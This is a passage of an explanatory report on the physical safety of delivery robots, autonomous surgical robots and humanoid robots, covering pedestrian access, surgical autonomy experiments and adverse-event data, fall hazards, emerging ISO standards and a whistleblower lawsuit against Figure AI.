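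A person walking nearby is a better safeguard than someone watching 19 screens, so the hidden operators probably made the streets safer. But the public, and perhaps officials, may judge the robots by how they perform with that help. A good record with an operator a few steps behind is weak evidence of how the robots will perform once the company removes the operator.

The study doesn't measure how often operators stepped in, so it can't show how much help the robots needed. Operators may not have followed every robot. A building manager said he could tell a "test day" by the young man walking behind the robot, which suggests that nobody followed it on other days. The study also covered only two weeks in government-backed test areas, which limits what it can show about Starship or other companies in America.

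### People who did not agree to take part

Pedestrians who encounter a delivery robot have not chosen to use it, as customers have, or been trained to work around robots, as factory workers can be. Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* quotes Yariel Diaz of Serve Robotics, an American delivery company, defending its service in the city as "an option for the consumer" and "not a mandate". This is true for customers, but pedestrians on the robot's route are not given that option.

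John Roberts, a Chicago resident, liked the robots until he and his family had to dodge one on a walk. He thought it was wrong that they had to make way for it on what he called "the one strip reserved for walking" (MyJoyOnline, *'We had to get out of the way'*). His petition to suspend the robots had about 4,400 signatures.

Cheon and Shin saw the same pattern in Seoul and call it "robot privilege". When a person stood in the way, the delivery robot honked or played a message asking them to let it pass, and people usually moved. It drove silently around dogs, boxes and other robots. Its designers evidently assumed that people would step aside if asked.

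Elected officials can decide on the public's behalf whether to allow delivery robots on pavements. A city couldn't function if every newcomer to the pavement needed everyone's permission, and pedestrians don't individually agree to bicycles or pushchairs. But in some places companies started using the robots before officials had a chance to decide. Ardy Kassakhian, mayor of Glendale, California, complained that "no one asked us for permission", and councillors there didn't know at first which company was supplying the robots.

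### Pedestrians who cannot step aside

Having to step aside is a nuisance for most people, but it can be impossible for someone in a wheelchair if the only free space is down a kerb. A deaf person may not hear the robot's message, and a blind person may hear it without knowing which way to move. Critics say the robots block pedestrians, especially those who use wheelchairs or other mobility aids, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*

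Robots can also get stuck where disabled people most need a clear path. In Seoul, some stalled at pavement ramps, which wheelchair users need to reach the road. Tactile paving, the raised surface that guides blind people, repeatedly disrupted the robots' routes.

Operators reply that their machines can improve access. Coco Robotics shares data with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind and partially sighted people, in four American cities. Its robots can send the app the locations of obstacles such as badly parked scooters. This is useful, but it doesn't help someone whose way is blocked by a robot.

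Trevor Thomas, who manages Santa Monica's robot programme, told Next City that he rarely gets complaints about the 50 to 100 robots there. This is mildly reassuring, but people can complain only if they know whom to contact, and someone who now avoids a street because of the robots may never complain.

### The operators' case

The strongest argument for delivery robots is that they are small and slow and can replace cars. Before the 2020 bill, Arizona limited them to 200 pounds (91 kg) without cargo and normally to 7 mph. At those limits, a robot has about one two-hundredth of the energy of a 1.5-tonne car travelling at 25 mph. (The bill, as introduced, allowed 12 mph on pavements, which would almost triple the robot's energy.)

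Low energy makes a fatal impact much less likely, but an older person can be badly hurt just by falling over.

According to Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*, Kelly Jones of Serve told Glendale's council that the company had made 20,000 deliveries there since January 2025, typically over less than 1.5 miles, and that this meant 20,000 fewer car trips. The estimate of car trips avoided is probably too high, since some customers would have walked to the restaurant or not ordered at all. But avoiding even half as many would be a real benefit for people crossing the road.

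Serve also says that more than 99% of its deliveries go off without a hitch, according to CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom, city leaders to take a closer look*. It had made about 17,000 deliveries in Glendale at the time, so up to 170 could have had a problem. Without a definition of a hitch, we can't know whether forcing a pedestrian into the road would count as one. A fair comparison of robots, cars and bicycles would need the number of injuries per delivery for each.

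### What cities have decided

Kassakhian wanted Glendale to suspend the robots until the city understood their effects. Another councillor, Ara Najarian, saw nothing wrong with them and said they weren't causing accidents. In July 2026 the council decided against an immediate suspension and chose to develop rules for a citywide pilot, as city staff had recommended. Kassakhian has called for insurance requirements, accessibility standards and limits in crowded areas.

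This is a sensible compromise if the city uses the pilot to collect the missing information, including near misses and how often remote staff step in. The council would learn little about safety from counting only completed deliveries.

Other cities have been stricter. Toronto has banned the robots from pavements since 2021, and San Francisco keeps them to less busy areas. In Chicago's 1st Ward, nearly 83% of about 500 people who answered an online survey strongly opposed letting the robots into more of the ward, and the local alderman blocked the expansion. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, so opposition in the ward as a whole may be lower.

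Cities in Arizona have less freedom to do this. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1222. Applicability of laws to personal delivery devices* allows local rules only if they are consistent with state law. The 2020 bill, as introduced, would have barred cities from limiting the robots' hours or zones in ways that conflict with state law. If Tempe's council wanted to keep robots away from garage entrances at busy times, it might have to persuade the state legislature first.

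## Surgical robots that carry out steps of an operation themselves

Surgeons use robots in millions of operations a year, and in nearly all of them a person controls every movement. A few research machines now clip, cut and burn soft tissue by themselves while people watch. If something goes wrong, a delivery robot can usually stop, but a patient may keep bleeding after a surgical robot stops.

### Who moves the instruments

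The dominant surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. Its arms hold a camera and long, thin instruments that enter the body through small cuts. The surgeon sits at a console, watches the camera image and moves hand controls, and the arms copy the movements. This is teleoperation, even though the surgeon is usually in the same room. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

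Some machines have performed surgical steps themselves for decades. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) dates autonomous surgery to 1991, when a robot called PROBOT removed prostate tissue. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and the lasers then cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Robots that prepare bone for a hip or knee implant similarly follow a plan the surgeon has approved.

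Robots that cut bone are closer to automation than autonomy because people decide the cuts before the machine starts. Bone suits this approach because it keeps its shape. Soft tissue stretches and slides as the instruments pull on it, so a robot has to keep working out where to move next.

### The levels of surgical autonomy

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) sorted machines into five levels of autonomy. They screened almost 38,000 records from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, and found 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared between 2015 and 2023.

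| Level | Name | What the robot does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan for the particular patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4 | High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 |
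| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates with no human involved | 0 |

One of the Level 2 robots removes prostate tissue with a jet of water after the surgeon completes a treatment map. Of the three Level 3 robots, one mills bone, one positions the needle guide for prostate biopsies, and one harvests hair follicles for transplants.

No newer count appears to have replaced this one. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, still cites the count's figure of 86% at Level 1. It also describes the Level 3 systems as capable of suturing, though none of the three sutures.

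Other researchers rate the same machines differently. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at Level 4, while *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0, meaning no autonomy. A level therefore means little unless the scale is named. Lee and colleagues add that risk also depends on the procedure. A mistake at Level 3 matters much less in a hair transplant than near a major artery.

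### The gallbladder experiment

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a robot perform one phase of gallbladder removal on pig organs outside the body. Surgeons remove gallbladders about 700,000 times a year in the United States. In the phase the robot performed, they close the bile duct and the artery that lead to the gallbladder with clips, then cut each between the clips. A bad cut can spill bile or damage nearby tissue.

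The team, based at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, used da Vinci arms but replaced the surgeon at the controls with two learned models. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary on an AI education site, explains how they work together:

1. Every three seconds, the upper model takes in the five latest pictures from the camera inside the body.
2. It produces the next step in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also decides whether the robot needs to correct a mistake and, if so, produces a correction such as moving the right arm to the right.
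3. The lower model receives the correction if there is one, and otherwise the next step.
4. It combines these words with the camera pictures to generate about two seconds of arm movement.

Both models learned by copying people who had controlled the robot through the phase on 34 pig gallbladders. In some recordings, the operators deliberately made mistakes, such as missing a grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. *SRT-H* (2025), the team's project web page, argues that a robot will always make some mistakes in a long procedure, so it must be able to recover from them.

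The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight organs not used in its training. It corrected itself about six times per organ (ZME Science, *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*) and took roughly five minutes on each (Newser, *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming*, 2025). In one case, the clip applier moved to clip both tubes at once, and the higher-level model redirected it to one.

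In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly and over a shorter distance but took about 41% longer. For this comparison, the team had altered the robot's instruments to imitate clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same organs.

ZME Science's headline overstates the result. The robot did only the clipping and cutting, and it paused for people to load clips and swap tools.

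Eight organs are also too few to show that failures are rare. A robot that failed on 30% of organs would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 consecutive successes. Small error rates build up over many steps. If each of the 17 steps independently succeeded 99.9% of the time, about 1.7% of operations would contain a failure, or about 12,000 patients a year if robots did every American gallbladder removal.

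### What a living patient would add

A living patient bleeds, and the blood can hide the tubes the robot has to find. Breathing moves the organs, and tissue or instruments can block the camera. The robot still performed well when the team coloured some tissue with red dye, but the dye did not keep flowing as blood does from a cut artery.

Medical Brief's *AI surgical robot performs gallbladder op autonomously* (2025) reports that Axel Krieger, who led the research, compared the robot to a vehicle that can "navigate any road, in any condition". The experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because although the organs varied in shape and appearance, none was bleeding or moving with a patient's breath.

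An older robot, STAR, had already stitched bowel in living pigs. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, 2021) describes how STAR generated plans for the operation and let the operator choose among them. STAR relied on a special camera and near-infrared markers attached to the tissue, whereas the Johns Hopkins robot used ordinary colour video.

### Rabbits and pigs in 2026

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues, from Seoul National University Hospital and the company Rosota, reported a test on live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and trained a model on 849 recordings from four rabbits. The model then controlled two robot arms operating on four others, with a surgeon supervising.

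The robot completed the removal of the appendix in three of the four rabbits. Each run lasted between 15 and 34 seconds, including 3 to 5 seconds of cutting through the tissue with an electric current. In the fourth rabbit, a limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before it began, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived and showed no visible abnormality during a week of observation.

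The surgeon had to press a key to tell the robot which stage the operation had reached. The software meant to identify the stage from video matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time because the images differed from those it was trained on. In simulation, using a similar program's predictions instead of the correct stage cut the success rate from 81% to 25%. The upper model in the Johns Hopkins robot also has to identify how far the operation has progressed, so it may have the same problem when a hospital uses a different camera.

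Yee and colleagues also found that testing a model by how accurately it predicts a surgeon's recorded movements, a common method, can be misleading. They compared five versions of their model in simulation. The more accurate a version was on this test, the more often it put dangerous strain on the point where the instruments enter the body. This happened in 6% of runs with the least accurate version and 69% with the most accurate, so a regulator who judged the versions on recordings alone would have picked the most dangerous one.

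Under software control in the live animals, the robot's instruments never strayed more than 0.84 mm from the entry point. Every reading above the 5 mm safety limit that day came while a person was steering. The comparison is rough because people and software controlled the arms at different stages, but it gives some support to the claim that robots can be steadier than people.

A soft robotic catheter also entered the pancreatic duct by itself in two live pigs, according to *Modular magnetic soft robotic catheter enables visualized intervention in the pancreatobiliary tree* (2026). It took 223 seconds on average, compared with 253 under an operator's control. The team made only 11 attempts of each kind and did not examine the tissue for damage under a microscope.

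In another 2026 trial, humanoid robots removed gallbladders from two live pigs, but surgeons teleoperated the robots, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports that the surgeons also clipped the tubes with ordinary instruments because no clip applier fitted the robots.

There is no known trial of a robot like these on a human patient. Newser reports that the Johns Hopkins researchers think one could happen within a decade.

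### Harm from the robots already in use

Nearly all the evidence on harm to patients comes from robots that surgeons control. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) searched the FDA's public database of device problems for the years 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, according to a summary in the 2026 review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*. Surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in those years, or about 12,000 for each reported death.

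Injuries and deaths together stayed at about 83 per 100,000 procedures from 2007 onwards. The rate of reported problems was more than twice as high in fields such as heart surgery as in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons used the robots most. Surgeons' experience with the robots may explain part of that gap, but heart operations are also more dangerous.

Many of the malfunctions were physical. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of reports, electricity arced in 10.5%, and instruments activated unintentionally in 8.6%. System and software errors made up 5%. Autonomous software running on the same arms and instruments would not remove these faults.

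The database probably undercounts incidents, because individual doctors report voluntarily, although manufacturers must report certain problems they learn of. The robot didn't necessarily cause a reported death, since the patient may have died of their illness or a surgeon's mistake. The reports also don't show how the same patients would have fared without a robot.

More recent studies cover narrower groups of devices. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 521 reports on hip replacement robots from 2017 to 2021. More than half of the problems were hardware failures during surgery. Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021), in *Robotic stapler use*, found reports attributing 31 complications of at least moderate severity to robotic staplers since 2014. They couldn't calculate a complication rate because they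 didn't know how often surgeons had used the staplers.

Surgeons performed almost twice as many da Vinci procedures in 2025 as there were robotic procedures in the whole 14-year study. The old death rate is therefore a poor guide to today's machines, and an even poorer guide to robots that choose their own movements.

### How quickly a surgeon must notice a mistake

The Level 2 and 3 robots that the FDA has cleared act only after a surgeon has reviewed the plan. This is a good safeguard for operations on bone, because the surgeon can study the plan before cutting begins. When a robot decides its next movement every few seconds, the surgeon has no complete plan to approve and must catch mistakes as they happen.

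In the three successful rabbit operations, the cutting current was on for 3.0, 3.2 and 4.6 seconds. Rafaela Vasquez took three seconds to respond to an alert on the night of the Tempe crash. A surgeon that slow would have reacted as the current was about to stop in two of the rabbits. A surgeon watching for that exact moment would probably be faster. A 15-second run also leaves little time for attention to drift, but staying alert through a five-minute phase for the hundredth time is much harder.

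A robot that corrects itself also makes it harder for the surgeon to judge when to step in. The Johns Hopkins robot made corrections about once a minute. A surgeon who stepped in each time would save little effort, but one who learned to wait for the robot to recover would also wait when it failed to.

One solution is to treat steps that the robot can't undo differently from steps that it can repeat. The robot can retry a missed grasp, but if it cuts the wrong tube, the patient may need another operation. It could therefore pause before each clip or cut until the surgeon confirms it. The rabbit robot had some protection of this kind. The current could flow only if the cutting jaws were closed, the software had requested it twice in a row and an operator's safety switch allowed it. Surgeons can start to confirm steps out of habit, though, so they should have to check the exact place that the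 robot is about to cut.

Under the FDA's definition of a robotically assisted device, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure. That is reasonable when the surgeon makes every movement. If software chooses the cut and the surgeon has only two or three seconds to object, the surgeon could be blamed for an error they had little control over, a position Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

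### Whether surgeons would lose their skills

Someone has to finish the operation if the robot can't. In the FDA reports up to 2013, surgical teams switched to a non-robotic technique in 7.3% of the events, and the surgeon in Seoul had to complete the fourth rabbit's operation by hand.

Autonomy could gradually weaken this ability. Suppose a surgeon removes 100 gallbladders a year and a robot does the clipping and cutting in 95 of them. The surgeon then practises those steps in only five operations, which are likely to be the hardest. Trainees would be worse off, because they normally learn on routine cases before attempting difficult ones.

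Nobody knows how large this effect would be, because hospitals don't yet use robots like these on patients. Lee and colleagues ask what new skills training programmes would have to teach, but maintaining existing skills is at least as important. Hospitals could have surgeons do some routine operations by hand, though they would then lose some of the benefits they bought the robot for.

### What a patient should be told

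A patient who agrees to "robotic surgery" today almost always agrees to an operation in which a surgeon moves the instruments. *Surgery 4.0* warns that the term already has too many meanings. If software will choose the movements, the surgeon should explain this beforehand in plain words. The patient should also know who will be watching, whether that person can finish the operation by hand, and how many living patients the robot has operated on.

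FDA clearance alone isn't enough to answer the last question. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, though these included all three at Level 3. The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 through a route that requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Through a series of small changes, each cleared this way, a robot could become much more autonomous without a trial on patients.

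Advertising is not a reliable guide to a robot's features, since the makers of three robots promoted machine learning features that did not appear in the FDA's summaries. Patients also need a real alternative, so the hospital must still have a surgeon who can do the operation without the software.

### Too few surgeons, and uneven ones

Supporters of autonomous surgery argue that there are too few skilled surgeons. *ImitateCholec*, which describes a public collection of recordings of gallbladder operations for training robots, cites a growing global shortage as the reason for the work. The Johns Hopkins researchers say that robots could reduce human error and bring consistent care to underserved regions, according to Medical Brief. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, also attribute interest in these robots to better precision and fewer errors.

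Some evidence supports the argument that robots could reduce the effects of uneven skill among surgeons. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* concludes that supervised robots have matched or beaten experts in precision and consistency when joining soft tissue. The catheter robot's times also varied less than the operator's. Comparisons with experts may understate the benefit, because the patients of tired or less able surgeons have the most to gain.

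The shortage of surgeons is a weaker argument for the robots that exist now. A surgeon had to supervise the rabbit operations from start to finish. The Johns Hopkins robot was slower than a surgeon, so using it would take up more of a surgeon's time if one had to watch throughout. Robots would relieve the shortage only if one surgeon could oversee several operations at once, or if someone with less training could supervise. But a patient with a cut artery can't wait for a shared surgeon to become free, the way a Waymo car can wait for an answer from a shared pool of assistants.

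Regions with the fewest surgeons are also the least likely to have someone who can take over from the robot. But some patients there get no operation at all, and for them even a robot somewhat worse than a good surgeon could be an improvement. A fair trial there would compare the robot with the care patients now receive.

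## Humanoid robots: machines that can fall when the power is cut

Stopping a surgical robot may leave the patient bleeding, but the machine stays where it is. If someone cuts the power to a two-legged humanoid, its legs go limp and it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. Standing still is safe only if the robot can keep its balance. Even so, several companies plan to sell humanoids that work beside people without fences, and a few have begun to put them in homes.

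### How hard a falling robot hits

The energy that a robot releases in a fall depends on its mass and on how far its centre of mass drops:

E = m × g × h

Here m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and h is the distance its centre of mass falls. For a 60 kg robot whose centre of mass falls 0.8 m, this gives 60 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 470 joules. A 7 kg bowling ball would have to fall almost 7 metres to release as much. A delivery robot at Arizona's old limits of 91 kg and 7 mph has about the same energy, but the humanoid can release this energy by falling from a standstill.

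A person underneath would absorb only part of that energy, because the robot's legs may fold on the way down and the floor usually takes some of the impact. But a hard elbow, or a metal box in the robot's hands, would concentrate the blow on a small area.

Force limits make some factory arms safe to touch, but they do little to reduce the danger of a fall, because gravity drives it. Keeping a humanoid a safe distance from people is also harder. An arm moving at 1 m/s that needs 0.4 seconds to stop must stay about 1.1 metres away. A humanoid 1.8 metres tall could stop in time and then topple, so it might need up to 1.8 metres more. Few busy warehouses can keep almost 3 metres clear around every robot.

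### Stopping without falling

Engineers can make a humanoid crouch or sit down before its power goes off. This requires a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest, rather than a category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once. Crouching also makes a later fall less harmful, because halving the height of the centre of mass halves the energy of the fall.

A safety system can itself make a humanoid robot fall, as happened with Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that the third generation of Digit relied on a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over when communication between the two failed. Engineers later put a safety controller inside Digit and added a category 1 stop, which also works if the robot loses its connection.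 A 2025 announcement by Agility Robotics also lists two emergency stop buttons, one on the robot and one on a wireless control pendant.

A controlled stop depends on the battery, motors, balance sensors and software all working until the robot is down. The robot may still fall if a knee motor has failed or it has slipped on a wet floor. Spare motors and batteries would help, but they add weight, which makes any fall worse.

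Another option is to replace the legs with a wide, heavy base on wheels, which stays upright without power. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, notes that legged humanoids are less predictable than similar wheeled robots and a bigger risk to people nearby. But a wheeled robot can't climb stairs, and a base wide enough to steady it while it lifts a box to a high shelf may not fit between the shelves. A robot that has to balance on two wheels can also still fall when the power is cut.

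The simplest option is to keep people away. Agility has put every Digit it has deployed behind physical barriers. This is safe as long as nobody goes inside, but it takes up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't put 10-by-20 plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres). Fences also rule out some of the most useful jobs, such as stacking goods on a pallet that a worker then takes away.

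### A standard that is still in committee

There is no finished international safety standard for factory robots that balance. According to a proposal for one from ISO, the international standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 covers service robots but doesn't apply in factories.

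The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. According to ISO's summary of the committee draft, it covers industrial robots with two legs, four legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The draft covers normal use and misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, which was also the test in the lawsuit over Wanda Holbrook's death.

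The standard would also apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover private homes or shops open to customers. It leaves out robots that a person steers the whole time. It also excludes underground work, nuclear sites and explosive atmospheres, even though the case for sending a robot instead of a person is strongest there.

ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/WD 25785-1*. By September 2026 it had reached committee review, and 89 member countries had yet to vote on it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. In March 2026 DIN, the German standards body, began a project to adopt it as a German and European standard.

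Even a finished ISO 25785-1 would cover only the robot. ISO plans a second part on fitting these robots into a workplace, where many of the hard decisions arise. A humanoid that can sit down safely in an empty aisle may be dangerous if it does so at the top of a ramp, or while holding a 20 kg box above someone's head. For the same reason, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 treats safety as a property of the whole application.

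Agility helps to write the standard and an American technical report on the same subject. Its engineers have more experience than most with humanoids in real factories, so leaving them out would be a mistake. But the company has an interest in requirements that its product can meet, which is a good reason to include competitors, safety inspectors and workers' representatives on the committee.

A study group at the IEEE, an international association of engineers, has looked at humanoids more broadly and grouped the missing standards under three topics: how to classify the robots, how to measure their stability, and how they should interact with people. The group can only recommend work, so its conclusions do not bind manufacturers.

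Committees also have to decide how much to trust the software that detects people. Agility is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification on the use of AI in safety functions. The company argues that makers should measure how often a detection model fails and why, then keep checking it after the robot starts work. This is sensible, since a model that performs well in one warehouse may miss people in another with darker aisles or different uniforms.

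### What Digit 5 does when someone approaches

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, it stands 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kg, about twice as much as an earlier Digit. If its centre of mass dropped 0.8 metres, it would release about 1,010 joules, more than double the energy of a 60 kg robot falling the same distance.

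Agility calls its goal "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance from them, not that people can safely bump into it. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told TecnoAndroid that the robot's response depends on how it detects a person. If someone is some way off, Digit 5 moves aside or waits for them to pass. If they come very close, it can fold its legs and sit. Lights and sounds warn people when it is about to move.

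Velagapudi described the sensors only as several types of vision-based sensor. An onboard Nvidia computer runs the software that detects people, and a separate safety controller triggers the response. Like a separate monitor on a factory arm, this controller can override the planning software, but it still depends on the sensors to detect the person. A large box in the robot's arms or a stack of pallets could block the sensors' view.

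The robot also needs enough warning to sit down. If sitting takes two seconds, someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 metres, so the robot would have to detect them from further away than that. A worker who steps out from behind a shelf a metre away would reach the robot before it had sat down.

Sensors mounted around the building could help with blind corners. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is working on this with FORT Robotics, which also supplies a pendant that lets a person stop a robot immediately. These sensors need a connection to the robot, so Digit 5 still has to be able to sit down by itself if the connection drops. The pendant, like the remote monitoring of delivery robots, helps only if someone is watching the right machine.

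### Who has checked that it is safe

No independent body appears to have certified Digit 5. Velagapudi said in September that Agility was still building the safety file, the evidence that certifiers would need. TechAU reports that the company expects Digit 5 to carry the CE mark required for sale in the European Union, so the robot did not have one yet. Agility plans to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027 and begin general sales by the end of that year.

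Agility will also take part in an inspection programme run by Nvidia, according to Humanoid Guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter*. The programme covers software, computing systems and cybersecurity. Nvidia says several established certifiers, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise its inspection lab as part of their own process. An American accreditation board has approved the lab, so its inspections should have some credibility. But Nvidia supplies the computer that detects people for Digit 5, so its inspection can't replace one by an organisation that doesn't sell to Agility.

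Agility was more confident in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview published before the launch, where it acknowledged that cooperative safety was a hard problem but claimed to have solved it. That claim is hard to reconcile with a safety file that was still unfinished in September 2026. Agility also reports that Digit passed a field safety inspection at a customer's site, according to Gend's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a technology vendor's blog. That inspection took place before Digit 5, when the robots worked behind barriers, so it is weak evidence about a robot without them.

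Digit 5 could still spare workers some strain injuries, because it can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (22.7 kg). Agility Robotics told the US Senate that it focuses on manual jobs with high injury rates and high staff turnover. But a Digit behind a barrier can already do some of the lifting, so removing the barrier adds benefit only in jobs that a barrier makes impossible.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

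Robert Gruendel, a safety engineer, claims that another American company, Figure AI, was much less careful. Investors valued the Californian maker of humanoids at $39 billion in 2025. Gruendel, its head of product safety, joined in October 2024 and lost his job on 2 September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November. He alleges that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns.

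Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* details Gruendel's most striking allegations, which are about force. He says he ran impact tests on the Figure 02 model in July 2025. The robot allegedly moved at superhuman speed and hit with 20 times the force that causes pain. By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee and left a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in its steel door.

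A well-designed robot can still produce a high force in a test. A humanoid that lifts heavy boxes and gets up from the floor needs strong motors, and engineers run impact tests partly to find the worst case. It matters more whether anything stops the robot from using that force near a person. Gruendel's complaint is serious on this point too. According to Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, he alleges that employees stood close to the robots without barriers, proper training or dependable emergency stops, and that the robots could not reliably detect people.

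Gruendel says he worked on an emergency stop for Figure's robots, and that the company first supported the project, then largely abandoned it. He also claims that Figure removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. An emergency stop that simply cuts power to a legged robot could make it fall and injure the person the stop is meant to protect, so a good one takes real engineering work. That could explain a delay, but not letting people stand next to the robots in the meantime.

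The allegation about the safety plan concerns investors as well as workers. Gruendel says he prepared a detailed plan to present to two prospective investors. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel claims Figure "gutted" the plan in the same month it closed a large investment round. According to the complaint, he warned executives that others could see the change as fraudulent. A start-up may have honest reasons to revise a plan, such as a new design that removes a hazard. The emails and the two versions of the plan should show whether Figure had any.

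Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says the company originally cited a change in business direction, and that he had received a $10,000 raise and a note praising his work only weeks before his dismissal. If the documents confirm this, Figure will have to explain the discrepancy, although a good review in July doesn't rule out a real dispute in August.

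In June 2025, while he still worked at Figure, Gruendel wrote on LinkedIn that it had a "safety-forward approach" to developing its products. This seems to help the company, but the post was mainly about the battery, and employees rarely criticise their employer in public.

The published accounts of the case date from the weeks around the filing, and Figure had not yet responded in court when Kalil wrote. The claims about force, the refrigerator and the safety plan are therefore one side's allegations. A verdict might not settle them, because the lawsuit is about why Figure fired Gruendel. A jury could decide that the company punished him for complaining without deciding how dangerous the robots were.

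### A remote operator in the living room

Gruendel's account matters to people outside the company because Figure wants to sell robots for the home. Figure put its next model, Figure 03, into homes for early testing in late 2025, according to a product liability lawyer's article on Mondaq, a legal news site. That model has foam padding on its limbs and touch sensors in its hands. These changes are sensible, and padding spreads the force of a blow, but the robot is still heavy when it falls.

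Homes are harder than factories for any robot that has to avoid people. Children and pets move unpredictably, the lighting changes and furniture hides things. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data for AI, made this point in an interview that Koetsier (2026) summarises in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*. Cass reckons that humanoid makers are about ten years behind self-driving car companies in collecting and learning from failures. His company sells help with this, so his estimate deserves some caution. The comparison is reasonable, though, since even Waymo's cars still make mistakes around school buses.

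Some makers deal with a robot's limitations by having a person take over. 1X Technologies sells a home humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. The Mondaq article puts NEO at "roughly 60-70% autonomy" and says that a remote operator in California, wearing a virtual reality headset, handles the rest. It doesn't define the percentage or give a source for it. The operator would handle six to eight of every 20 chores if the percentage refers to chores, and could be connected for hours if it refers to time.

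Remote operation makes some jobs safer because a person can recognise that a toddler is about to grab a hot pan, or that an instruction makes no sense, when the robot's software might not. However, the operator can't feel the robot's surroundings. The robot must also keep its balance without the operator's help, because a dropped internet connection could otherwise make it fall in someone's kitchen.

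Remote operation reduces privacy because the operator sees the inside of the buyer's home through the robot's cameras, and may see medicine on a table or a child getting dressed. Even with no operator connected, a home humanoid may record video and sound, map the floor plan and learn when people come and go. A buyer can agree to this, but guests and children usually haven't agreed.

American privacy law covers parts of the problem. Federal rules require a parent's verifiable consent before an online service collects data from a child under 13. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers such as face scans, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 for each violation. If a robot scanned the faces of eight dinner guests without consent and a court counted one violation per guest, damages could total $8,000 to $40,000. The Illinois legislature wrote its law with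 apps and public kiosks in mind, so courts would have to decide how it applies to a machine that needs to recognise people to avoid them.

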